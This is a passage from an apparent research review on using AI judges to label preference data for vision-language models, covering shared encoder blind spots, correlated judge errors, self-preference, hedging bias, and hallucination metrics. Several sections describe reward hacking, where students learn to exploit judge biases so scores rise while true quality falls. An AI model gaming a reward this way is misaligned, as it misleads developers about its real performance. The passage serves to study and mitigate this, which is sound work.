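The clearest evidence that an encoder can cause such errors comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which introduced the MMVP benchmark. Its researchers searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes similarly (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, encodes differently (below 0.6). They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%.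 LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP scored lower than that, while people answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

The questions cover nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. With only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Larger CLIP-type encoders clearly improved on only two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition", so a judge with a bigger encoder of the same type may still make mistakes about which way a dog is facing.

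These pairs show that encoder blind spots exist, but the researchers chose them because CLIP fails on them, so they don't show how many everyday errors have this cause. The search also compared one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA receives a vector for each patch, and these may keep details the summary loses.

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for errors in ordinary web images. They collected about 950,000 pictures in which a multimodal model reported an object that an object detector did not find, such as a leopard in a photograph of beads. They then tested whether the pictures that misled one model also misled others. Two of the other models, both from the Prismatic family, have the same language model but different encoders, CLIP and SigLIP. The ranges in the table cover two ways of searching for the pictures.

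| Model that the pictures first misled | Its encoder | Share that also misled the CLIP version | Share that also misled the SigLIP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | SigLIP | 49–60% | 34–44% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | CLIP | 59–64% | 38–44% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | CLIP | 63–67% | 46–51% |

PaliGemma's errors misled the SigLIP version less often than the CLIP version, the opposite of what we would expect if errors carried over mainly between models with the same type of encoder. The CLIP version did worse on every set, by 15 to 21 points, and the gap was only slightly larger for errors that came from CLIP-based models. So in this test the encoder had a large effect on how many errors a model made but little effect on whose errors it repeated. Part of the SigLIP version's advantage comes from answering yes less often in general, since it also did so when the object was there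 (77% against 83% for the CLIP version).

The language model mattered at least as much. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT have the same encoder, but PaliGemma's pictures misled the one with Vicuna 43% to 49% of the time and the one with Llama only 22% to 26%. Newer models from other families did better still, with the pictures misleading Qwen2-VL about 19% of the time on average and Llama 3.2 about 11%. Qwen2-VL's 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions hardly differed. A judge based on either model would therefore have caught most of these errors if asked directly about the object.

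### Details that the encoder keeps and the answer ignores

As with self-feedback, a judge that shares the student's encoder can still catch an error if the encoder kept the relevant detail. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) attributes some hallucinations to the encoder, because CLIP alone identified the right object in only 83.3% of cases on one part of POPE. But LLaVA scored 91.3% on the same part, and it gets all its information about a picture through CLIP, so CLIP's vectors must contain information that its own matching of images and text misses. *NoLan* (2026) reports that even where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated an object, its encoder detected with high accuracy whether the object was there.

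In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal vectors. They checked whether LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had encoded an object and its color, material or shape, using more than 6,000 images. Most of the models' errors occurred even though the models had encoded the evidence. This limits how much a shared encoder can explain shared blind spots, at least for simple attributes of objects.

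Different models also tend to ignore the same images. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, the probabilities barely changed. When samples were ranked by this measure, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.40 overall, 0.51 for models in the same family and 0.37 for models from different families.

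Zhang attributes the agreement across model families to similarities in how their encoders learned to match images with text. Shared expectations could also produce it, since any model can guess that grass is green without looking at the picture. A model can also ignore a picture without being wrong about it. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B made errors on 15% of the samples where blurring mattered least and 25% of those where it mattered most.

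When shared errors come from expectations about what a picture should show, giving the judge a different encoder may not help. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on pictures that contradict familiar patterns. The models were right only 18% of the time, and about three quarters of their answers described the familiar pattern instead of the picture. Asking again didn't help, because about 93% of the answers stayed the same over five runs. Recent models also repeat their errors on tasks where no familiar answer exists. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to report eight colors in order. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

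### How often two models are wrong together

For training, the useful quantity is how often the judge is wrong when the student is wrong. If both have the error rate $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $r$, then

$$P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{student wrong}) = p + r(1 - p)$$

With $p = 0.2$ and unrelated errors, the judge would miss 20% of the student's errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) provides realistic values for $r$ from a comparison of 17 multimodal models from eight families on about 20,000 questions. The average correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. At those values, the judge would miss 74% of the student's errors if it came from the same family and 62% if it came from another. Choosing a judge from another family would therefore help, but most of the overlap would remain.

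These percentages are probably too high. The benchmark grades an answer by how many of ten annotators gave it, so every model scores lower on questions where the annotators disagree. The largest family in the sample includes three fine-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which raises the correlation within families. Answering a question is also harder than checking a claim about it.

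Models tend to fail as judges on questions they can't answer themselves. *MMErroR* (2026) had models classify the errors in flawed solutions to visual problems, then answer the original questions. They answered correctly much more often on problems whose errors they had classified correctly. Some problems may simply be hard both to judge and to answer, but either way, a model's labels are less reliable on problems it would get wrong itself.

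### Favoring a caption and missing its error

Researchers have studied a related problem, self-preference, in more detail. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models each write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

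A model may score its own captions highly because it is a lenient judge or because its captions are good. Their method, Philautia-Eval, removes both effects by standardizing the scores twice. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to the captions of writer $i$. Then

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - m_i}{s_i}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of judge $j$'s scores across the 12 writers. The second step does the same for each writer across the 12 judges, with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. The first step removes differences in strictness, and the second removes differences in writer quality, as the judges collectively rate it. The diagonal entry $\tilde{\Phi}_{ii}$ then shows how much higher a model scores its own captions than the other judges do.

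All 12 models had positive values, both with and without references. If each sign were a coin toss, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. Without references, the values ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B-D to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. These values are in standard deviations and can't exceed about 3.3 with 12 judges, so InternVL2.5-8B is close to the maximum. It stands out from the other judges, but the difference in points could still be small.

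The results showed signs of favoritism within model families. Four models built on Qwen favored one another in nine of the 12 possible combinations. LLaVA-1.5 favored its successors LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. Reused training data could explain this, since LLaVA-NeXT inherited LLaVA-1.5's connector and some of its instruction data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favored each other, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether the models have anything in common. Koyama and colleagues don't claim to have identified the causes.

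One of their examples does look like a blind spot. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave this caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks.

Favoring a caption is different from missing an error in it. A judge may detect the invented beekeeper and still score the caption highly because of its wording, while a judge that favors no model may overlook the beekeeper in every model's captions. Philautia-Eval can't detect an error that all 12 judges miss, because it uses their collective opinion to measure quality. Having people mark the errors in a sample of the 54,000 captions would show whether each judge misses the kind of error it makes itself more often than other judges do.

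Some favoritism would also do no harm in training. With on-policy data, the student writes both answers in a pair. If the judge adds the same bonus $b$ to everything this student writes, it compares $S(y_1) + b$ with $S(y_2) + b$, and the bonus cancels. The bonus matters when a judge compares answers from different models, for example to decide whether a student now performs better than another model.

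A preference for familiar text would not cancel out. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of text models and found a link between familiarity and judges' preference for their own family. Judges gave text from their own family an average probability of about 0.50 per token, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%. If multimodal judges behave similarly, they may favor the answer with more predictable details, even if those details aren't in the picture.

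### Deserved and undeserved preference

The text research also shows how easily self-preference is confused with quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that is better than its opponent every time is right to prefer itself every time. In Awuni and colleagues' data, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 points more from their own family's judge than from the others.

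*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores as the measure of quality and found that self-bias varied by model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and the small Llama 3 model underrated its own answers.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is correct, from harmful self-preference, where it is wrong. Larger judges and longer reasoning reduced the harmful kind, but it persisted on questions that the judge itself got wrong. By contrast, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the more capable of 20 models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. However, it compared answers of equal quality,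 so this result concerns taste more than missed errors. Having judges score separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, August 2026), a multimodal study, found no consistent self-preference. It examined whether models abandon correct visual reasoning when a user insists on a wrong answer. Three judges, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, labeled the responses of models that included some from their own families. Being from the same family changed the odds of a judge finding that a model had abandoned correct reasoning by a factor of only 1.02. The Claude judge was somewhat stricter with Claude.

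This doesn't contradict Koyama and colleagues. Islam and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer and asked whether the model had given in to the user, so the judges didn't need to work out what the picture showed. The result suggests that a judge given the correct answer is unlikely to favor related models. It provides almost no evidence on whether judges miss the same visual details as the models they judge.

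### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy for favoritism is to average the scores of several judges. Koyama and colleagues built a panel called Pomms, which combines GPT-4o with four smaller open models and sets their weights from human ratings. The panel's preference for any of the 12 writers stayed between −0.90 and 0.67 on the same standardized scale. But it agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone did, with a rank correlation of 56.4 versus GPT-4o's 56.1 on one set of captions and 59.0 versus 61.5 on another.

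That is what one would expect if averaging cancels the quirks that differ between judges and keeps the errors they have in common. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth when the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine text models from seven families, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel did no better than its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on two others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and finds that differences in family, prompt or training seed don't remove the shared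 errors.

A panel of judges can still be useful when its members make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations for labeling product data. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed every individual configuration. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

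Bugaud's results with images are in between. The 17 models were worth about 2.9 independent voters, and a weighted vote beat the best model by only 0.4 points. On 2.5% of the questions the best model was right and the vote was wrong, often because several models from the same family made the same mistake. Having each family vote as a unit corrected about a quarter of those errors. But the best version of this method raised overall accuracy by only half a point, and it made the vote slightly less accurate on a test of reading text in images.

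A labeler with a different type of encoder should help with errors like those in MMVP. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, adding DINOv2 features to LLaVA improved its answers about visual details, although replacing too much of CLIP made it worse at following instructions. That weakness might be acceptable in a labeler that only answers yes-or-no questions. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also argues for combining encoders. Both papers study the model that answers, so they don't show how changing the labeler's encoder would affect its student.

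Object detectors have better evidence behind them, because Augustin and colleagues used one to train a model. They fine-tuned PaliGemma to answer no on pictures where it had reported an object that the detector didn't find, and included pictures that did contain the object. Its accuracy on a human-checked set of similarly misleading pictures rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, while POPE accuracy fell by less than a point and captions got slightly worse. The detector's labels were fairly reliable: when people checked 3,800 of the pictures it had labeled as lacking the object, 5.2% did contain it and 7.8% were unclear. But this detector only checks whether an object is present, so it can't be used to check whether the man on the left is holding the umbrella or what a blurred sign says.

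Known answers avoid the judge's blind spots, whether they come from an answer key, a planted edit or a person who looked at the picture, but it is hard to get enough of them. Kohli cites a 2025 theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The theorem concerns evaluation, but a developer who wants to know which errors a labeler misses faces the same problem.

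The direct test would be to train matched students under related and unrelated judges, but nobody appears to have done this. The RLAIF-V experiments come closest. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated less after training on feedback from LLaVA-NeXT, a close relative, than after training on feedback from OmniLMM. So a related judge can be very useful, but LLaVA-NeXT was also much larger than OmniLMM.

The two Prismatic models in *DASH* would make good labelers for a cleaner test, because they differ mainly in their encoders. Researchers could first adjust them to be equally accurate on a general set of claims, then have both label the same answers from a CLIP-based student and train one copy of the student on each set of labels. If shared encoders matter, the copy trained on the CLIP-based labeler's labels should keep more of the errors that CLIP causes, even if both copies make the same total number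 of errors.

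## What does a student learn from its judge's mistakes?

A student keeps the errors its judge overlooks, and it learns something false when the judge ranks the worse answer higher. How much harm these wrong rankings do depends on whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose we have 1,000 preference pairs. In each pair, one answer is more accurate and one is more hedged, with more phrases like "appears to be". In half of the pairs, the more accurate answer is also the more hedged one. Two labelers each choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time, but the first makes mistakes at random and the second leans toward hedged answers.

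| Labeler | Correct when the accurate answer is more hedged (500 pairs) | Correct when it is less hedged (500 pairs) | Correct overall | Pairs in which the hedged answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 400 | 400 | 800 | 500 |
| Bias toward hedging | 475 | 325 | 800 | 650 |

These labelers have the same overall accuracy, but the second one's labels favor hedging by 650 to 350, while the first one's don't favor it at all. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because it only makes the 65% figure more precise.

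Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, the wrong pairs cancel some of the right ones, and at the start of DPO the net pull toward accuracy is $1 - 2\epsilon$ of what perfect labels would give. With 20% errors, that is 60%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction called robust DPO, which subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels. If $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labeled and $\mathcal{L}_{-}$ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

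$$\mathcal{L}_{+} + \frac{\epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon} \left( \mathcal{L}_{+} - \mathcal{L}_{-} \right)$$

At the start of training, the correction amounts to multiplying every step by $1/(1 - 2\epsilon)$. In the example, it restores the pull toward accuracy from 0.6 to 1. But it is designed for random errors, so with the biased labeler it also strengthens the pull toward hedging, from 0.3 to 0.5.

Experiments with text confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on a standard test when a quarter of its training labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all were. Its reasoning score fell more than the average, from 72.2% to 61.9%, when the share of random labels rose from a quarter to half. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about human raters, argues that,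 unlike random errors, consistent errors persist through ordinary training.

When Li and colleagues built VLFeedback, they tested an extreme form of consistent bias by always labeling the longest answer as better. Training Qwen-VL-Chat on these labels lowered its perception score on MME from 1,439 to 1,334, whereas training on GPT-4V's ratings raised it.

### Judges that reward hedging

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (November 2026) traced one such bias from the judge to the labels and then to the student. They took LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench and used fixed rules to change only their style. The rules changed "there is" to "there appears to be", for example, and gave each answer an opening phrase about being based on the image and a closing sentence with no checkable content.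 Three strong proprietary models then graded both versions on the benchmark's six-point scale.

| Judge | Average score, original | Average score, restyled | Answers flagged as hallucinated, original | Answers flagged, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 54 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 61 | 58 |

The increases of 0.17 to 0.20 points are statistically significant for all three judges, so this weakness isn't confined to small models. The judges also had the benchmark's human-written answers to check against. The changes in flagged answers are too small to mean much.

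Some of the extra credit may be defensible, because more than half of the original answers contained a hallucination and "there appears to be a dog" is arguably a milder mistake than "there is a dog". But the rules added hedges to correct statements too, and a student that gets credit for hedging everything doesn't learn when to be unsure. The experiment also added hedges, stock phrases and length all at once, so it doesn't show which of them the judges responded to.

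Liang and colleagues next looked for the same preference in VLFeedback, which GPT-4V had labeled. They used only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. "Appears to be" and its variants were 1.85 times as common in the preferred answers.

These counts don't prove that GPT-4V chose the answers because of their hedges. Some of the answers were GPT-4V's own, and these averaged 4.70 out of 5, while no other model averaged above 3.95. If GPT-4V hedges more than the other models, the high ratings of its own answers could alone produce the difference. The student would learn to hedge either way, since the training data doesn't record why one answer won.

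After DPO on pairs with these labels, the student, LLaVA-1.5-7B, used 2.3 times as many hedges across three benchmarks. On MMHal-Bench, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. Longer answers may explain part of the 2.3-fold increase, since it compares total counts. Training a copy of the student on the same pairs with random labels would show how much of the rest came from the labels.

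### Labels from the student's own features

Liang and colleagues replace the judge with a measurement taken inside the student. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each of a model's internal vectors using a few active features from a large dictionary. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it represents each token's 4,096-number vector, taken halfway through the language model, with at most 64 of 20,480 features. Only image tokens can activate 6,144 of these features, and only text tokens can activate another 6,144. Both types can activate the remaining 8,192, and training encourages each of these to represent the same concept in images and text. For example, one responds both to zebras in photographs and to the word "zebra".

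The score uses only the shared features. If $S_T$ is the set of shared features that the answer activates and $S_V$ is the set that the image activates, then

$$\text{grounding score} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

An answer that activates 50 shared features, 45 of which the image also activates, scores 0.9. Mentioning a bottle that isn't in the image would lower the score by activating shared features that the image doesn't. Hedges should have little effect because phrases like "seems to" tend to activate text-only features rather than shared ones. In pairs labeled this way, the preferred answers had 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones.

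The features come from a frozen copy of the student, so this is a kind of self-feedback and has the same limits. The table shows results for on-policy training.

| Student | Source of the labels | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No training | 52.7% | 35.6% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Judge | 42.3% | 28.7% | 50.8% |
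| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shared features | 23.0% | 23.8% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | No training | 50.7% | 30.8% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Judge | 37.0% | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Shared features | 25.3% | 20.9% | 52.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | No training | 27.0% | 62.4% | 71.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | Judge | 29.3% | 60.6% | 70.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Shared features | 19.3% | 45.4% | 71.1% |

The feature-based labels reduced hallucinations for every student, with little or no loss of coverage. The judge's labels barely helped InternVL3-8B, the newest student. Separating the features into three groups was essential. Without the image-only and text-only groups, the same score lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate only to 42.3%, the same as with the judge's labels.

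With VLFeedback's existing answers, the feature-based labels cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench further, to 18.7%, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4V's labels. But coverage fell to 48.0%, while GPT-4V's labels raised it to 54.3%. Coverage probably fell because the preferred answer was the shorter one in 76% of these pairs, compared with 59% of the on-policy pairs. To check whether the student hallucinated less only because it described less, Liang and colleagues compared the two trained models on the 442 AMBER images for which both mentioned the same real objects. The feature-trained model hallucinated in 15.8% of these descriptions and the judge-trained one in 31.7%.

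A separate test controls for both style and length. Liang and colleagues took more than 2,000 accurate captions and changed one object in each to a plausible one that wasn't in the image, for example replacing a fork with a knife. The score from LLaVA-1.5-7B's features ranked the accurate caption higher in 88.4% of pairs, compared with 79.3% for the judge.

These tests all count objects, which the score detects best. It is unclear whether the score can distinguish a man feeding a horse from a horse feeding a man. The comparison is also limited to judges that rate whole answers. Claim-level checking should remove much of the same bias, because rewriting an answer as plain questions discards the introduction and most of the hedges. Comparing feature-based and claim-level labels on the same pairs would be more informative.

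### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A judge's bias does more harm the harder a student trains on it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term over-optimization, also commonly called reward hacking, for training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while actual quality eventually falls.

Suppose a student can describe an image in 6, 12 or 18 claims. The first six cover obvious things, and 95% of them are true. Of the next six, 80% are true. The last six describe details the student can barely make out, and only 60% are true. Each true claim adds one point to the score, and each false claim subtracts two. The judge uses the same scale but catches only 30% of false claims and counts the rest as true.

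| Claims in the description | Judge's score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 14.5 | 6.3 |

Going from 6 claims to 12 raises both the judge's score and the true score. Beyond 12, each extra claim raises the judge's score by 0.64 points and lowers the true score by 0.2. Moderate training with this judge improves the student, but more training makes it worse.

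The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how much the judge's mistakes affect the student. In the derivation of DPO, the best solution multiplies an answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the judge overrates an answer by 0.2, that answer becomes $\exp(0.2/\beta)$ times too likely relative to a correctly rated one, which is about 7 times with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 55 times with $\beta = 0.05$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

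### Giving the judge more facts

Sun and colleagues ran into this problem with LLaVA-RLHF in 2023. Their reward model started from the same kind of model as the student, so it often could not detect hallucinated answers. The student learned to write longer answers, which scored well but were no more accurate.

Their remedy, Factually Augmented RLHF, gives the reward model text about the image, both when it learns from human comparisons and when it scores the student. The text is five human-written captions for ordinary photographs, and three written explanations of the answer for one set of multiple-choice questions. They also penalized wrong answers to questions with known answers and subtracted points for length, a cruder fix than the length correction used in self-scoring. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter student.

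| Reinforcement learning | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench, all questions | MMHal-Bench, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| With facts and penalties | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model raised the GPT-4 grader's scores for the student's LLaVA-Bench answers but did not improve the student's MMHal-Bench score, which rose only when Sun and colleagues added the facts and penalties. They didn't test these additions separately, so the length penalty might explain some of the gain.

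After training, LLaVA-RLHF is cautious about the motorcycle photograph from earlier and no longer invents a rider. It describes the motorcycle as parked, answers that the image doesn't give enough information about the rider's gender, and then goes through the possibilities without stating plainly that nobody is riding. This is better than guessing, but it resembles the hedging that Liang and colleagues measured.

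A more recent method, *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives the judge statements about the image but not the image itself. It extracts these statements, such as the length of a line in a diagram, from a strong model's correct solutions to mathematics problems. A text-only judge then rewards the student for each statement its answer reflects. The researchers avoided a multimodal reward model because they expected it to introduce more reward hacking. Both methods need a correct description of the image in advance, so neither helps with images that only the student can interpret.

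### Judge scores and true quality during training

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots the training reward against a better measure of quality. The team trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions that the model should either answer or refuse for safety reasons. The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and favored refusals. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, which was not used in this training, judged the results.

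The 2-billion-parameter student's reward rose throughout training while the quality of its responses steadily fell, ending about one point lower on a ten-point scale than before reinforcement learning. The large judge classified 42.6% of this student's responses as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter student. However, 54.9% of the larger student's responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning. A reward that also compared responses with a reference answer reduced hacking to 25.5% for the smaller student and 11.9% for the larger one.

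Yao and colleagues then added a reward for visual evidence, which they checked by looking for keywords. Hacking increased by two to three points at every model size, presumably because a student can name objects without looking for them. On chart questions, where a multimodal model checked the evidence, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. However, the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also measured the hacking, so the student may partly have learned what that model scores well. Because most of the rewards in this study were fixed rules, it is good evidence of what a flawed score can do, but it doesn't show how quickly a student would exploit a small multimodal judge.

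*CapRL++* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Its student, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, learned to write image captions from two judges of its own size. One, a reward model trained on many short captions written for image generators, favored captions that were too short. The other, Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, favored long captions, and the student learned to write long passages only loosely related to the image. Judges of the same size can therefore teach opposite habits, which suggests that the direction of a bias depends more on a judge's training than on its size.

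*CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption based on how well a text-only model can use it to answer multiple-choice questions about the image, rather than on a judge's opinion. If the caption mentions a red frisbee, the model can answer a question about the frisbee's color. Vague captions score poorly and padding doesn't raise the score, but the questions and their answers have to be reliable. Students trained this way wrote much better captions than students trained with either judge.

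In *Rationale Matters* (2026), a visual judge learned to compare answers while a helper model checked the grading criteria it wrote. With a weak helper, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the judge's accuracy was 76.5%, lower than the 80.6% it reached with the same training and no helper. The best helpers raised it to 82.9%. These scores all match whole numbers of pairs out of 170, so the judge got only seven more pairs wrong with the weak helper than with none.

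Even a fairly objective judge can mislead a student if it measures only one thing. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an image generator using an object detector to supply the reward. The detector's score rose steadily, while scores for human preference and visual quality fell. If a multimodal student is trained only to avoid mentioning objects that a detector can't find, its answers might similarly get worse in other ways.

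### Auditing released preference pairs

Developers often reuse public preference data, so any mistakes in it can spread to many models. *DT2IT-MRM* criticizes several of these datasets. It argues that position and style influence the labels proprietary judges give when they work without reference answers, and that RLAIF-V's weak open labelers limit the quality of its data.

In November 2026, Alqahtani and colleagues audited the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released with HSA-DPO. Two small proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, checked whether each preferred answer was clearly better grounded in the image than the rejected one. A pair passed if either model approved it. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they planned to train, then tried to repair the preferred answers in failed pairs, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the repairs. They repeated the audit with two worked examples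 in the prompts.

| | Without examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed | 568 (6.8%) | 1,254 (15.0%) |
| Repairs attempted | 473 | 1,063 |
| Repairs approved | 244 | 746 |
| Pairs used for training | 8,062 | 7,874 |
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination after training | 36.0% | 40.3% |

Adding two examples to the prompt more than doubled the number of failures, so neither count is a reliable estimate of how many pairs are bad. People didn't check any of the decisions. And if the auditing models favor hedged answers, as other judges did, they may approve the pairs that train the student to hedge.

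The audit didn't clearly improve training either. Ordinary DPO on the original pairs gave a rate of 37.7%, between the rates for the two audited versions. The three rates correspond to 108, 113 and 121 responses out of 300, and each comes from a single run. The audited versions also used a different loss, so the effect of cleaning the data is unknown.

A less laborious audit looks for labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the dataset. *RLTHF* (2025), which deals with text, trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then reversed every label the model disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in one well-known dataset and 20% in another. Students trained on the corrected labels did better. The method works for scattered mistakes because the reward model learns mostly from correct labels. It can't be relied on to correct a consistent bias, because the reward model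 learns the bias too. If the labels usually favor a hedged answer over a slightly more accurate one, the reward model will disagree with the few correct labels, and the method will reverse them.

An auditor can look for a consistent bias by comparing preferred and rejected answers on properties that shouldn't matter, as Liang and colleagues did when they counted hedges. The auditor can also remove the hedges and stock phrases from a sample of answers and have the labeler judge the pairs again. Every label that changes depended on style, and the auditor can find those labels without knowing what is in the pictures.

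## Do lower hallucination scores mean that the model sees better?

Lower hallucination scores are only partial evidence that the model sees better. Students trained on feedback usually make fewer false statements, but much of their improvement on the standard tests can come from describing less of the image or from answering "no" more often. Some of the reported differences are also too small for the tests to detect.

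A student model can score better without seeing any better. It can write less, or name only the objects it is most confident about. It can hedge, which Liang and colleagues found that strong judges reward. It can hallucinate less about the few kinds of object that a test counts without improving on the rest. If a model does the scoring, the student can also learn that model's preferences, especially when a related model labeled the training data.

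### Shorter captions score better

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which consists of two measures:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one such mention}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The program that computes these scores checks only for the 80 types of object labeled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person, and it does not count a "hot dog" as a dog. It treats an object as present if people outlined it in the image or mentioned it in their captions.

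Neither measure counts what a caption leaves out. Suppose a street photograph contains ten objects of these types. A model's caption names eight of them, then adds a bench and a dog that aren't there. Cutting the same caption off halfway, before the errors, gives a much better score:

| | Full caption | First half only |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects named | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Absent objects named | 2 | 0 |
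| CHAIR$_i$ (lower is better) | 20% | 0% |
| Counts as a hallucinated caption | Yes | No |
| Recall (share of the real objects named) | 80% | 40% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 80% | 57% |

Shorter captions would get lower CHAIR$_s$ scores even if every mention were equally likely to be false. If each mention has a 5% chance of being false, 40% of captions with ten mentions contain an error, compared with 23% of captions with five.

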